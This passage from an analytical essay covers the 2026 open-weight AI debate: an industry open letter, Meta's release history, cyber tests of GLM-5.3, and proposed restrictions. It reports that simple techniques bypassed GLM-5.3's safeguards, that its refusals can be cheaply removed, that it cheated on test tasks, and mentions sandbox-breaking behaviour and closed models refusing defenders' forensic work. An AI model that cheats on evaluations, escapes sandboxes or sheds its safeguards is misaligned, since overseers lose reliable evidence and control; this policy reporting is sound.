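The letter's requests to policymakers are equally easy for different camps to support. The signatories want more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and public investment in shared datasets and tools. Advocates of public AI would welcome both, although the letter doesn't propose giving the public a say in running anything. The signatories also ask officials to avoid "premature restrictions", a phrase acceptable both to companies that oppose all restrictions and to those that would accept some later.

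They treat distillation (training one model on another's outputs) similarly, defending it as a normal technique but saying that the law should deal with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Start-ups can read this as permission to train models on ChatGPT's outputs, while OpenAI can read it as support for its complaints about Chinese companies.

The letter's largest omission is the data used to train the models. The signatories want governments to invest in new datasets but do not suggest that developers should disclose what they trained on, so the letter would not address the Open Source Initiative's main concern. The letter also omits licence terms, the workers who label data, and the people whose writing or speech was used to train the models. None of the signatories promises to release a model.

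### Who signed and what they stood to gain

The 25 original signatories make their money in very different ways, but most would benefit if more people used open models:

| Kind of signatory | Original signatories | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers of chips and computers | Nvidia, Dell Technologies | More customers who run models on their own hardware |
| Cloud and communications companies | IBM, Microsoft, Telnyx | Fees for hosting or connecting whichever model a customer prefers |
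| Model developers | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to keep publishing, and cheaper data and computing |
| Companies that use models in their work or products | Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow | Lower costs and a stronger position when bargaining with suppliers |
| Investors and start-up groups | American Innovators Network, Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | More valuable start-ups and less legal risk |
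| Sites for sharing or comparing models | Arena, Hugging Face | More models to host or rank |
| Non-profits | The Linux Foundation, Mozilla | Progress towards their missions, and more influence in AI |

Several signatories belong in more than one row. For example, Nvidia sells chips and also publishes models, and Microsoft sells access to both closed and open models. Six weeks after the letter, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, another signatory.

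Mistral is French and Black Forest Labs is German, yet both signed a letter about American leadership. Mistral tells governments that openness gives them independence, which in Europe often means independence from the United States. Both companies would suffer if the American government restricted open models, so they had a practical reason to sign. They would find it harder to support American spending that helps their American competitors.

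Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, though both sell mostly closed models. An August copy of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 250 names under the same argument. They include Amazon, Nvidia's rivals AMD and Intel, the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, and Lambert's publication, Interconnects. Red Hat, which built a business on Linux, and EleutherAI, which created the Pythia research models, also signed.

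Anthropic did not sign the open letter. Neither did the Free Software Foundation, the Software Freedom Conservancy, the Open Source Initiative or Ai2, though these four may not have been invited. Apart from EleutherAI, the organisations with the strictest requirements for an open release are largely absent from the biggest campaign for open releases.

Axios argues that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Chipmakers gain from every additional model, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both preparing to go public, could see their profit margins shrink if models became a commodity. The rule works well for Nvidia and Anthropic but less well for OpenAI, whose own head of strategic futures had just warned that open models could lead to "AI communism".

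Google's signature is easier to explain, since Google rents out computers on which customers run open models. OpenAI had published open weights in 2025 and may have sincerely wanted to keep the option to do so again. Signing also carried very little risk, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to anything. For the same reason, OpenAI's signature is only weak evidence of its beliefs and gives almost no indication of what it will release.

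On the following Monday, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members support open models as tools for defence. Nvidia wrote in its announcement that the world needs both open and closed models, a statement Stallman could not have endorsed because he rejects proprietary software. That view suits Nvidia, which sells chips to the developers of both.

### What Zuckerberg said and what Meta released

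Meta, one of the original signatories, has changed its approach to openness twice in about two years. In July 2024, Zuckerberg published a letter supporting open-source AI alongside Llama 3.1. Time reported that he wanted to avoid repeating Meta's experience with Apple, which limits what Meta can build for the iPhone and takes a share of its revenue. If everyone built on Llama, no rival could put Meta in that position again. He also suggested that sellers of closed models warned about open ones out of financial self-interest.

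On safety, Zuckerberg argued that outsiders would find and fix accidental flaws, and that governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to police criminals who had similar models. He answered the objection that China would benefit by saying that its spies could probably steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mainly deprive universities and small businesses of access. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI objected that "his solution is to just give it to them for free". Miotti has a point about models that a company could protect, though Zuckerberg doubted that many companies could protect theirs.

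Meta had an unusually strong business case for giving Llama away. Columbia Journalism Review explained that Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had no cloud service to sell, so it could release the model for free and let those companies host it. In effect, Meta gave up very little income to weaken competitors that depended on such income.

A year later, in a July 2025 memo, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of superintelligence (Nolan (2025), *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reports that he acknowledged to investors the same day that Meta's approach might shift, but played down the importance of the change. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and promised that later members of the Muse family would be open, according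 to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

On August 10, 2026, less than three weeks after the open letter, Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta manifesto of about 6,500 words. His central idea is a balance of power. He argues that if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win bad cases, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hackers, businesses and governments, and concludes that people are safest when competing interests all have powerful AI. He thinks no single system could be benevolent towards everyone, because people want incompatible things.

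The lawyer example works because each lawyer can answer the other in front of a judge. It works less well when one side can do damage before the other can respond. Zuckerberg partly recognises this when he says that defenders need more computing power than attackers and sometimes better models. But then safety depends on giving some people more power than others, as well as giving everybody the same tools.

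His theory also requires less openness than the news coverage suggested. It calls for powerful AI to reach everyone, which Meta could achieve with a free app that runs on its own servers, without anyone downloading model weights. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and 16 of "open source", and found that he never mentioned advertising, Meta's main business. He promised only to "resume releasing some open source models soon".

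Other parts of his manifesto would divide the camps. He wants labs to give the government copies of their models before training is complete, so that officials can repair critical systems early. Civil libertarians would ask what else officials might do with them. He also wants looser rules on training data and defends a general right to learn from anything one can observe. Te Hiku Media, which guards its Māori recordings, would be unlikely to accept such a right.

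Meta's releases make his position more concrete:

| Date | What Meta or Zuckerberg said | What Meta released |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Open models spread power and are safer | The weights of its best model, Llama 3.1, under a restrictive licence |
| July 2025 | Meta must be careful about what it opens | Nothing new with the memo |
| April 2026 | The Muse family will include open models | Muse Spark, closed |
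| August 2026 | Powerful AI should reach everyone, and some open releases will resume | Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough for a laptop |
| October 2026 | Everyone should have access to the best models | The weights of Muse Spark 1.2, while a better model stayed closed |

According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), Meta made Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark and also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Meta released those weights just over nine weeks later, on October 15, under the name Muse Spark Open. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026) confirms that it is the same model. By then Meta had launched the more advanced Muse Wonder, which it kept proprietary. Alexandr Wang of Meta cited security and performance as reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open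 weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

Muse Spark Open is still a serious contribution. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion weights and can run at home on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Few homes have such computers, but a law firm or a university department could buy them. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some cannot. Such terms would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

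Zuckerberg kept his August promise, which covered only some models. Between 2024 and 2026, Meta went from publishing its best model to publishing a less advanced one. He gives a possible reason in the manifesto, where he says that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". Wang's concern about security may also be genuine. Outsiders cannot tell which reason decided the matter, because both lead to the same decision.

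### An ally that opposes the company

The digital-rights group Fight for the Future responded within hours of the manifesto. It said it had worked to destroy Meta's business of profiting from surveillance and almost never agreed with Zuckerberg, but had to agree with him about open source and decentralisation (Fight for the Future, 2026). Matt Lane, its senior policy counsel, called Zuckerberg "downright evil on his worst" day but right about the dangers of centralisation.

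Lane's reasons are mostly defensive. He argues that people can use AI to attack voting systems, or to profile and manipulate others, so the public needs capable models to understand and resist such attacks. He is less enthusiastic than Zuckerberg about AI's benefits, which he thinks may exist in specific contexts.

He also fears that Meta will copy Google's strategy with Android, using a free licence to win the market and then adding parts that only Meta controls. If everybody who used AI ran a system designed by Meta, he says, "even if it's fully open source, then we will have lost". An open licence cannot satisfy someone who holds this view, because the aim is to have many suppliers. The Associated Press (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) therefore had good reason to quote the group among the manifesto's critics, even though the group supports what Meta was asking for.

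### Why the alliance can stop a ban but not share a budget

Suppose Congress considers a law that forbids publishing the weights of any capable model. It would hurt nearly everyone who wants open AI. A start-up could not build on new models, and a scientist could not examine them. Lane would lose a tool for resisting surveillance, and Nvidia would lose some sales. Each of them may want far more than published weights, but almost all of them need at least that, so they can oppose the law together without discussing their reasons.

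If Congress dropped the ban and offered a billion dollars for open AI, it could give start-ups vouchers for computing power, though most of that money would go to cloud companies and chipmakers. It could fund Ai2, which publishes its data but whose models trail the leading ones. It could subsidise American companies' models to displace Chinese ones, or create a public service that competes with those companies. It could also help communities such as Māori speakers build smaller models on their own terms. Each choice would leave less money for the others, so the allies would have to decide what they want openness to achieve.

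The letter's request for shared datasets would cause conflict even if money were unlimited, because a single dataset of speech recordings cannot satisfy everyone. An open-science advocate wants to publish everything, Zuckerberg wants wide permission to train on other people's work, and Te Hiku Media wants the right to refuse.

Software developers faced these conflicts less often because writing software was cheap. Programmers who disliked a project's direction could fork the code, so people with different aims did not have to agree on a budget. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work by Howison, a co-author, which found that open-source cooperation depends on products that are cheap to create and distribute. Weights are fairly cheap to distribute, but training a leading model costs so much that people with different aims have to pool their money or depend on a company.

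A partial restriction could also break the alliance. If Congress banned only Chinese models, American developers of open models would lose some of their strongest competitors. To his credit, Zuckerberg opposes such a ban in his manifesto, even though Meta could gain from one. Some other signatories in the same position may be less firm.

### What self-interest proves

The simplest criticism of the letter is that companies signed it for money, and most of them probably did expect to benefit, but that doesn't make their arguments false. A hospital with its own copy of a model is harder to cut off, whether or not Nvidia sold it the chips. Dismissing everyone with an interest would also exclude almost everyone in the debate. Restrictions would protect the income that companies favouring them earn from closed models, as Zuckerberg pointed out in 2024. Non-profits have funders too, and Mozilla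 has long relied on Google.

A better version of the criticism is about the companies' choice of arguments. The letter doesn't mention training data, which companies that train on other people's work have a shared reason to avoid discussing. Even if every claim in the letter is true, that omission could mislead policymakers about what openness requires.

Smith and colleagues add that companies benefit from the variety of respectable reasons for openness. Because some people value full release and others value careful limits, a company can defend almost any degree of openness with reasons that somebody sincerely holds. Meta could appeal to personal freedom when it published Muse Spark and to security when it withheld Muse Wonder, and having both reasons available is convenient for the company even if it is sincere each time.

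A company's interest in a claim matters most when outsiders cannot check it. Anyone can compare the prices of open and closed models, so it matters little that a company profiting from the comparison drew attention to it. Safety claims are harder to check. Meta said in October that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds in the company's own framework, and published detailed results in a document accompanying the model. But it described the full evaluation report as "available soon", so people could download the weights before they could read all the evidence for releasing them. Since August, Zuckerberg has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and to review whether each release meets them. This is a check on him, but the directors still work for a company that wants the model to succeed.

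An ally's interests also help predict how long it will stay. In 2025, when Meta hoped to sell superintelligence, it began to reconsider what it gave away, much as Stallman had expected of practical-minded allies. The pragmatists on r/LocalLLaMA reasonably answer that they can take what a company offers while its interests match theirs. Meta cannot withdraw the Llama models they have already downloaded, but it has no obligation to supply the next one. Members of the forum, which is named after Llama, now discuss models from many other developers.

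## Misuse of open-weight models: the evidence and the replies

Meta cannot withdraw the Llama models that criminals have downloaded. Anyone who wants developers to publish weights has to accept this. In 2024, arguments about the danger relied mostly on predictions. By December 2026, people had test results, some figures on real attacks, and a case in which an open model helped the victim.

### What a developer gives up

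A company that runs a closed model can screen requests, close suspicious accounts, fix failed safeguards or switch the model off. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because it cannot recall the copies or monitor their use.

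An open-weight model still has one protection after release, its training to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it further. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), a news report on the dispute, mentions research showing that people can undo a model's refusals surprisingly easily.

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to reduce the danger when it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it gave selected partners access first, trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, believed no Chinese developer had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. But a person who runs GLM-5.3 at home can leave out the screening and monitoring systems.

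### Marginal risk, step by step

A criminal's use of an open model does not prove that publishing it made anything worse. The same criminal might have managed with a search engine, an older program or a closed model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore asked researchers to estimate marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. Their method has six steps. For a model that can find weaknesses in software, they might go like this:

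1. Name a specific threat, such as a gang that breaks into hospitals' computers for ransom. "Cyber risk" is too vague to measure.
2. Find out how much of this harm happens already, without open models.
3. Look at the existing defences, such as software updates, backups and the police.
4. Gather evidence of what the open model adds. If a free scanning tool finds the same weaknesses, the model adds little, however impressive its test scores are.
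5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added threat. Hospitals' suppliers might use the same model to find the weaknesses first.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty, so that people who disagree can see where they part.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of them. They concluded that the research at the time wasn't enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. This criticism applied to both sides, because a study that fails to measure a risk doesn't show that the risk is small.

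Assessing marginal risk works better for deciding on one release than for setting a policy that will last many years. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before it, every developer can compare its model with last month's free alternative and accurately report a small marginal risk. After ten releases, attackers may have abilities that nobody would have agreed to release all at once.

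The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the American president on telecommunications, adopted the idea of marginal risk in a report of July 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It advised the government not to restrict the models then available, to collect evidence about new ones, and to be ready to act if the evidence changed. That advice is now more than two years old and concerned models much weaker than today's, so neither side can settle much by quoting it. But governments and companies have since done a good deal of the monitoring the agency called for.

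### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected security partners because the model was unusually good at attacking software. On September 29, the company reported that GLM-5.3, a model with similar skills, was now available to everyone. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared the two models on isolated computers.

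In one test, the models had to write a complete, working attack on a known flaw in a browser component. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In another test, GLM-5.3 completed 4 percent of 100 tasks that involved taking full control of open-source programs, and Mythos Preview completed 6 percent. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3, both scored zero on these tasks, and that Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

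GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview performed similarly on these figures, but the results are too close to rank them. A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be luck, and even four successes in 100 tasks are weak evidence for a threshold. Another result is more striking. A researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, and with less than an hour of the researcher's attention, the model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.

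Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models that had their safeguards in place. Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's restraints at about $1,200. He values local models because nobody else can change them or take them away, and he finds it uncomfortable that this same property causes the problem.

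Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers and governments fear open ones. But others have reached similar findings about the model's abilities. On September 17, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

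A more technical objection is that test scores can mislead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security firm Irregular got GLM-5.3 to complete attacks with several stages, but also caught the model breaking instructions and cheating on tasks. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is. This is less of a problem for Anthropic's strongest evidence, which concerns attacks on a browser, because such an attack either works or does not.

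The results fill much of the gap that Kapoor and colleagues identified at step four. Attackers already had GLM-5.2, which could not do the hardest tasks, and closed models, which would usually refuse to do them. GLM-5.3 therefore added to what attackers could do. This does not establish how much harm it added, because a working attack is only one part of a successful crime.

### How far open models trail

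The usual way to estimate what open models will soon be able to do is to compare them with earlier closed models. The published estimates for cybersecurity look more different than they are:

| Who measured | Open model | Comparable closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026, separate skills | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
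| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (August) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 4 to 5 months |

AISI had found that open models lagged by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so they appeared to be catching up. The institute's longest test in July was an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no staff defending it, which makes it easier to attack than many real targets, but the testers also did little to get the best performance from the open models. The government testers at CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity.

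The larger figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, against 157 for GPT-5.4 and 162 for GPT-5.5. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Epoch's figure also appears to count back from October. Counting from GLM-5.3's launch in August would make the gap about four or five months, much closer to AISI's figure. Epoch's method shows how old the abilities of the best available open model are today, while AISI's is better for predicting how long a new ability in a closed model will take to reach the public.

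AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the newest estimate, finds that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held while the abilities available to everyone have risen. The gap alone can therefore reassure people too much, because even if attackers are always five months behind, they still become more dangerous every month.

The gap also doesn't account for cost. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro got less far, but at that price an attacker can afford many attempts.

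### What three months can change

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of the gap. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run the same flawed program. A closed model becomes able to find the flaw, its developer warns the supplier, and the supplier publishes a fix. Every two months after that, half of the hospitals still exposed install the fix. The closed model's safeguards stop nine out of ten attempts to misuse it. Later, a developer releases an equally capable open model that stops no such attempts.

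exposed hospitals = 1,000 × (1/2)^(gap in months ÷ 2)

| Time to prepare | Hospitals still exposed | Within attackers' reach without the open model | Added by the open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 31 | 3 | 28 |
| 7 months | 88 | 9 | 79 |
| 4 months | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| 1 month | 707 | 71 | 636 |

Shortening the gap from seven months to four gives the hospitals three fewer months to prepare and nearly triples the marginal risk. A developer that published first, with no gap, would expose all 1,000.

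The answer also depends on how well closed companies block criminals. If their safeguards stopped only half the attempts, the open release at four months would add 125 hospitals instead of 225. Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the marginal risk of open ones even though they make everybody safer, which is a reason not to look at marginal risk alone.

If half of the exposed hospitals took a year to install the repair, 794 hospitals would still be exposed after four months and 667 after seven. The hospitals would gain more from faster repairs than from a slightly longer gap. AISI notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged British organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI.

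The example also assumes that publishing a fix only helps. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee 2026), from Epoch AI, describes an exception. Firefox's developers publish fixes to its code before they send users the finished update, and GLM-5.3 used these fixes to work out attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. In this case, defenders have only the time between publication and update, however far open models trail closed ones. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could shorten that time without anyone restricting a model.

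### Looking for the harm

Uren (2026) wrote in *Lawfare* in June that open models had made the debate over access to Mythos moot. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren's claim was about two months early, since the open model GLM-5.2 was still well behind Mythos Preview. By September, open models had caught up with Mythos Preview, but newer closed models had moved ahead again.

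In early autumn, more than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert looked for damage and saw little public evidence that much had changed. He had earlier seen serious risks in publishing a model that was alone at the frontier, but he now wrote that even an open release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine". He expected more attacks, but nothing like the collapse he felt some safety advocates had predicted.

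Late October then brought so many disclosures of critical software flaws that people called it "Black October". On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" may have been the wrong word. He now expects the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. He still distinguishes this from public infrastructure failing, and points out that an attacker who finds a browser flaw must also get people to visit a page that exploits it.

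A wave of disclosures is also partly good news, because defenders report the flaws they find so that someone can fix them. Counts of victims would be better evidence. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked American adults in June and September whether they had experienced cyber incidents. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports no detectable increase. But the second poll took place only weeks after the release of the GLM-5.3 weights, and it missed any incidents from October onward. People may also not know that someone has broken into their bank or hospital.

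Reported attacks involving AI have risen. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, lists 80 attacks from 2025 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that AI was used, and 177 from 2026 up to November 17. AI carried out part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. The compilers caution that they count published reports, which depend on what investigators notice. A bigger problem for arguments about open models is that the reports name the model in only 119 of the database's 289 attacks since 2023.

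In these figures, reported attacks more than doubled and AI did more of the work, as Lambert's critics would expect. But part of the rise may be due to investigators looking more closely, and attackers who get round a closed model's safeguards do not need open weights. Lambert had also predicted more attacks, so a higher count does not refute him unless the damage is much greater too.

### When closed models refused the victim

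Hugging Face's investigators used GLM-5.2 in July 2026 because the commercial models they tried first had refused the forensic work. A safeguard given only suspicious code has trouble telling an investigator from an attacker, since both may ask what the code does.

*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a case similar to Hugging Face's, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its team's requests for security work. Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker for weaknesses. These two cases show that strict safeguards can hinder defenders, though they cannot establish how often this happens. An estimate of marginal risk should include this effect at step five.

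GLM-5.2's readiness to comply with requests made it helpful to Hugging Face, but also makes it helpful to criminals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given by the non-profit SaferAI. Defenders who want a model that never asks for an explanation have to accept that attackers will have it too.

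Companies with closed models can partly address the defenders' complaint. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, though Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. Companies can also give trusted defenders a less restricted model. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. This is the best evidence that a temporary limit on access can protect people who never use the model.

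Anthropic chose those partners, though, and a small company facing an emergency is unlikely to be among them. As a compromise, Zhipu let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts this temporary limit with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Developers can repair an urgent flaw in two weeks, but persuading a thousand hospitals to install the repair takes longer.

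Hugging Face also didn't need the strongest model. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, but it could do the work because it didn't refuse the requests and could be run privately. The case is therefore strong evidence against restricting every capable open model. It is weaker evidence for publishing the next one immediately, because defenders would still have GLM-5.2 if developers delayed releasing the weights of a much more dangerous model.

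### Which beliefs this evidence tests

These findings matter most to advocates of permissionless innovation, who rely on society surviving its mistakes and punishing the people responsible. Epoch AI's polls give some support to the belief that society will survive, though the second poll came before October's disclosures. The belief that those responsible will be punished looks weaker, because someone who attacks a hospital with a downloaded model leaves the developer no account or record of questions. Thierer's exception for irreversible catastrophe remains untested. SaferAI measured whether GLM-5.2 refuses questions about biology, not whether the answers would let anyone cause an outbreak, and AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other abilities.

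Van Valkenburgh, a civil libertarian, accepted that criminals would benefit from open models, as they had from encryption, but expected defenders to gain more. Hugging Face's experience supports him, though his argument looks weaker if closed companies learn to help investigators while still refusing attackers. A better filter on a company's server would still not help Gladstein's dissident, who needs to keep her questions from a government.

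Widder and colleagues asked in 2023 why renting a model from a large company would be safer than downloading a similar one. Anthropic's tests partly answer the question, because techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude's. But hacking tests cannot settle objections based on concentrated power. Someone who accepts the results can still object to a company deciding which hospitals get the best protection. According to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing such concentration the clearest argument for open models.

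The evidence for restriction is also mixed. Holding back Mythos Preview gave defenders several more months, as advocates of restriction had hoped. But Zhipu ended that period, and no American company or official could prevent it. The case for holding back a new model depends on how many developers, in how many countries, will do the same. Governments that want independence face a similar difficulty, because if no foreign power can switch off a model, they can't switch it off when their enemies use it.

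Some commitments hardly depend on these facts. Stallman thinks a program's author has no right to control its users, and he accepts that some of them will do terrible things. Scientists need training data to find out what a model learned, whether or not it can break into a browser. Te Hiku Media would want control over its Māori recordings even if no criminal ever used an open model, because it is worried about companies acting legally.

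## Which restrictions each camp accepts

Governments can restrict an open model by limiting the chips a developer trains it on, setting conditions for publishing the weights, or forbidding people to use the copies. Where a rule applies often matters more than how strict it sounds. Even a severe penalty for the developer doesn't affect copies already on other people's computers. A requirement to keep track of those copies may sound mild, but it can make open release impossible because no developer could comply.

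### A ban on using Chinese models

PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, some American officials considered banning companies in the United States from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would require American start-ups to rebuild products that ran on Kimi and American cloud companies to stop hosting it, but the weights would stay online, where a criminal gang abroad could still download them. The ban could also hurt victims of crime such as Hugging Face, an American company that was using a Chinese model that month to investigate a break-in it had suffered.

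The best argument for a ban is that American companies could come to depend on models with hidden flaws. A bank cannot easily tell from a model's weights whether the developer trained it to write subtly insecure code, and if thousands of companies build on such models, they all inherit the weakness. But the government could deal with most of that danger by keeping the models out of defence work and power stations, while still letting a start-up use one to summarise emails.

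Hardly anyone publicly defended a complete ban on open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that nobody admitted to leading the side against open weights, and that hostile officials stopped short of explicitly asking for a full ban.

### Amodei's statement

Many people suspected Anthropic, which sells only closed models and had not signed the industry's open letter, of advocating a ban on open-weight models. On July 27 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on the company's website that it had never done so. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them.

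Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to this, because the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army. He also fears that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will be seriously misaligned, with aims their developers did not intend. Open-weight models may be riskier here, because developers cannot withdraw or easily monitor them. But he wrote that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

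He proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should crack down on smuggling. He believes that China cannot build better models than America's without American chips.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation. Chinese companies that train on the outputs of American models can build much better ones than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
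- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. To be effective, the testing would have to be global, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

Amodei agreed with the open letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He worried most about biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending a population against it takes years. He wanted testing to settle these questions, and mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open models safer.

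### Masnick's reply on chips and distillation

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, replied two days later in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). He argues that Amodei opposes banning open models but would ban the conditions needed to make good ones.

He objects most to the proposal on distillation. If tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, he argues, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He considers distillation a form of learning rather than theft, and finds the complaint hypocritical from a company that paid a large settlement to authors after downloading pirated books. He objects less to chip controls, which he says at least aren't aimed at a business model. He accepts that safety testing is important, but expects compulsory tests to become paperwork that only the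 largest companies can afford.

Masnick is right about distillation if the worry is criminals with downloaded models. He doesn't answer Amodei's main fear, a secret Chinese military model, because China would never submit one to American testers. Limits on distillation might slow its development, which tests could not do. To rebut this, Masnick would have to show that the limits would fail or do too much harm.

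His claim that Amodei would ban everything that makes open models good is also too broad. Meta distilled its open Glimmer models from its own Muse Spark, and Amodei's measures would not have prevented that, although they might have required Meta to submit the resulting models for testing. Chinese developers would lose much more. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, which, as The Next Web points out, gives Anthropic a direct commercial grievance. Masnick doubts the accusation because customers had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total when K3 appeared.

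Neither chip controls nor limits on distillation affect weights that people already have. Chip controls make the next Chinese model harder to train, whether or not its developer plans to publish it. To limit distillation, a closed company can block accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of questions, and the government can punish whoever is behind them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested sanctions. Depending on how they are written, sanctions on Moonshot could deter American cloud companies from hosting Kimi, which would have some of the same effect as the ban that Amodei opposes.

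### Mandatory tests

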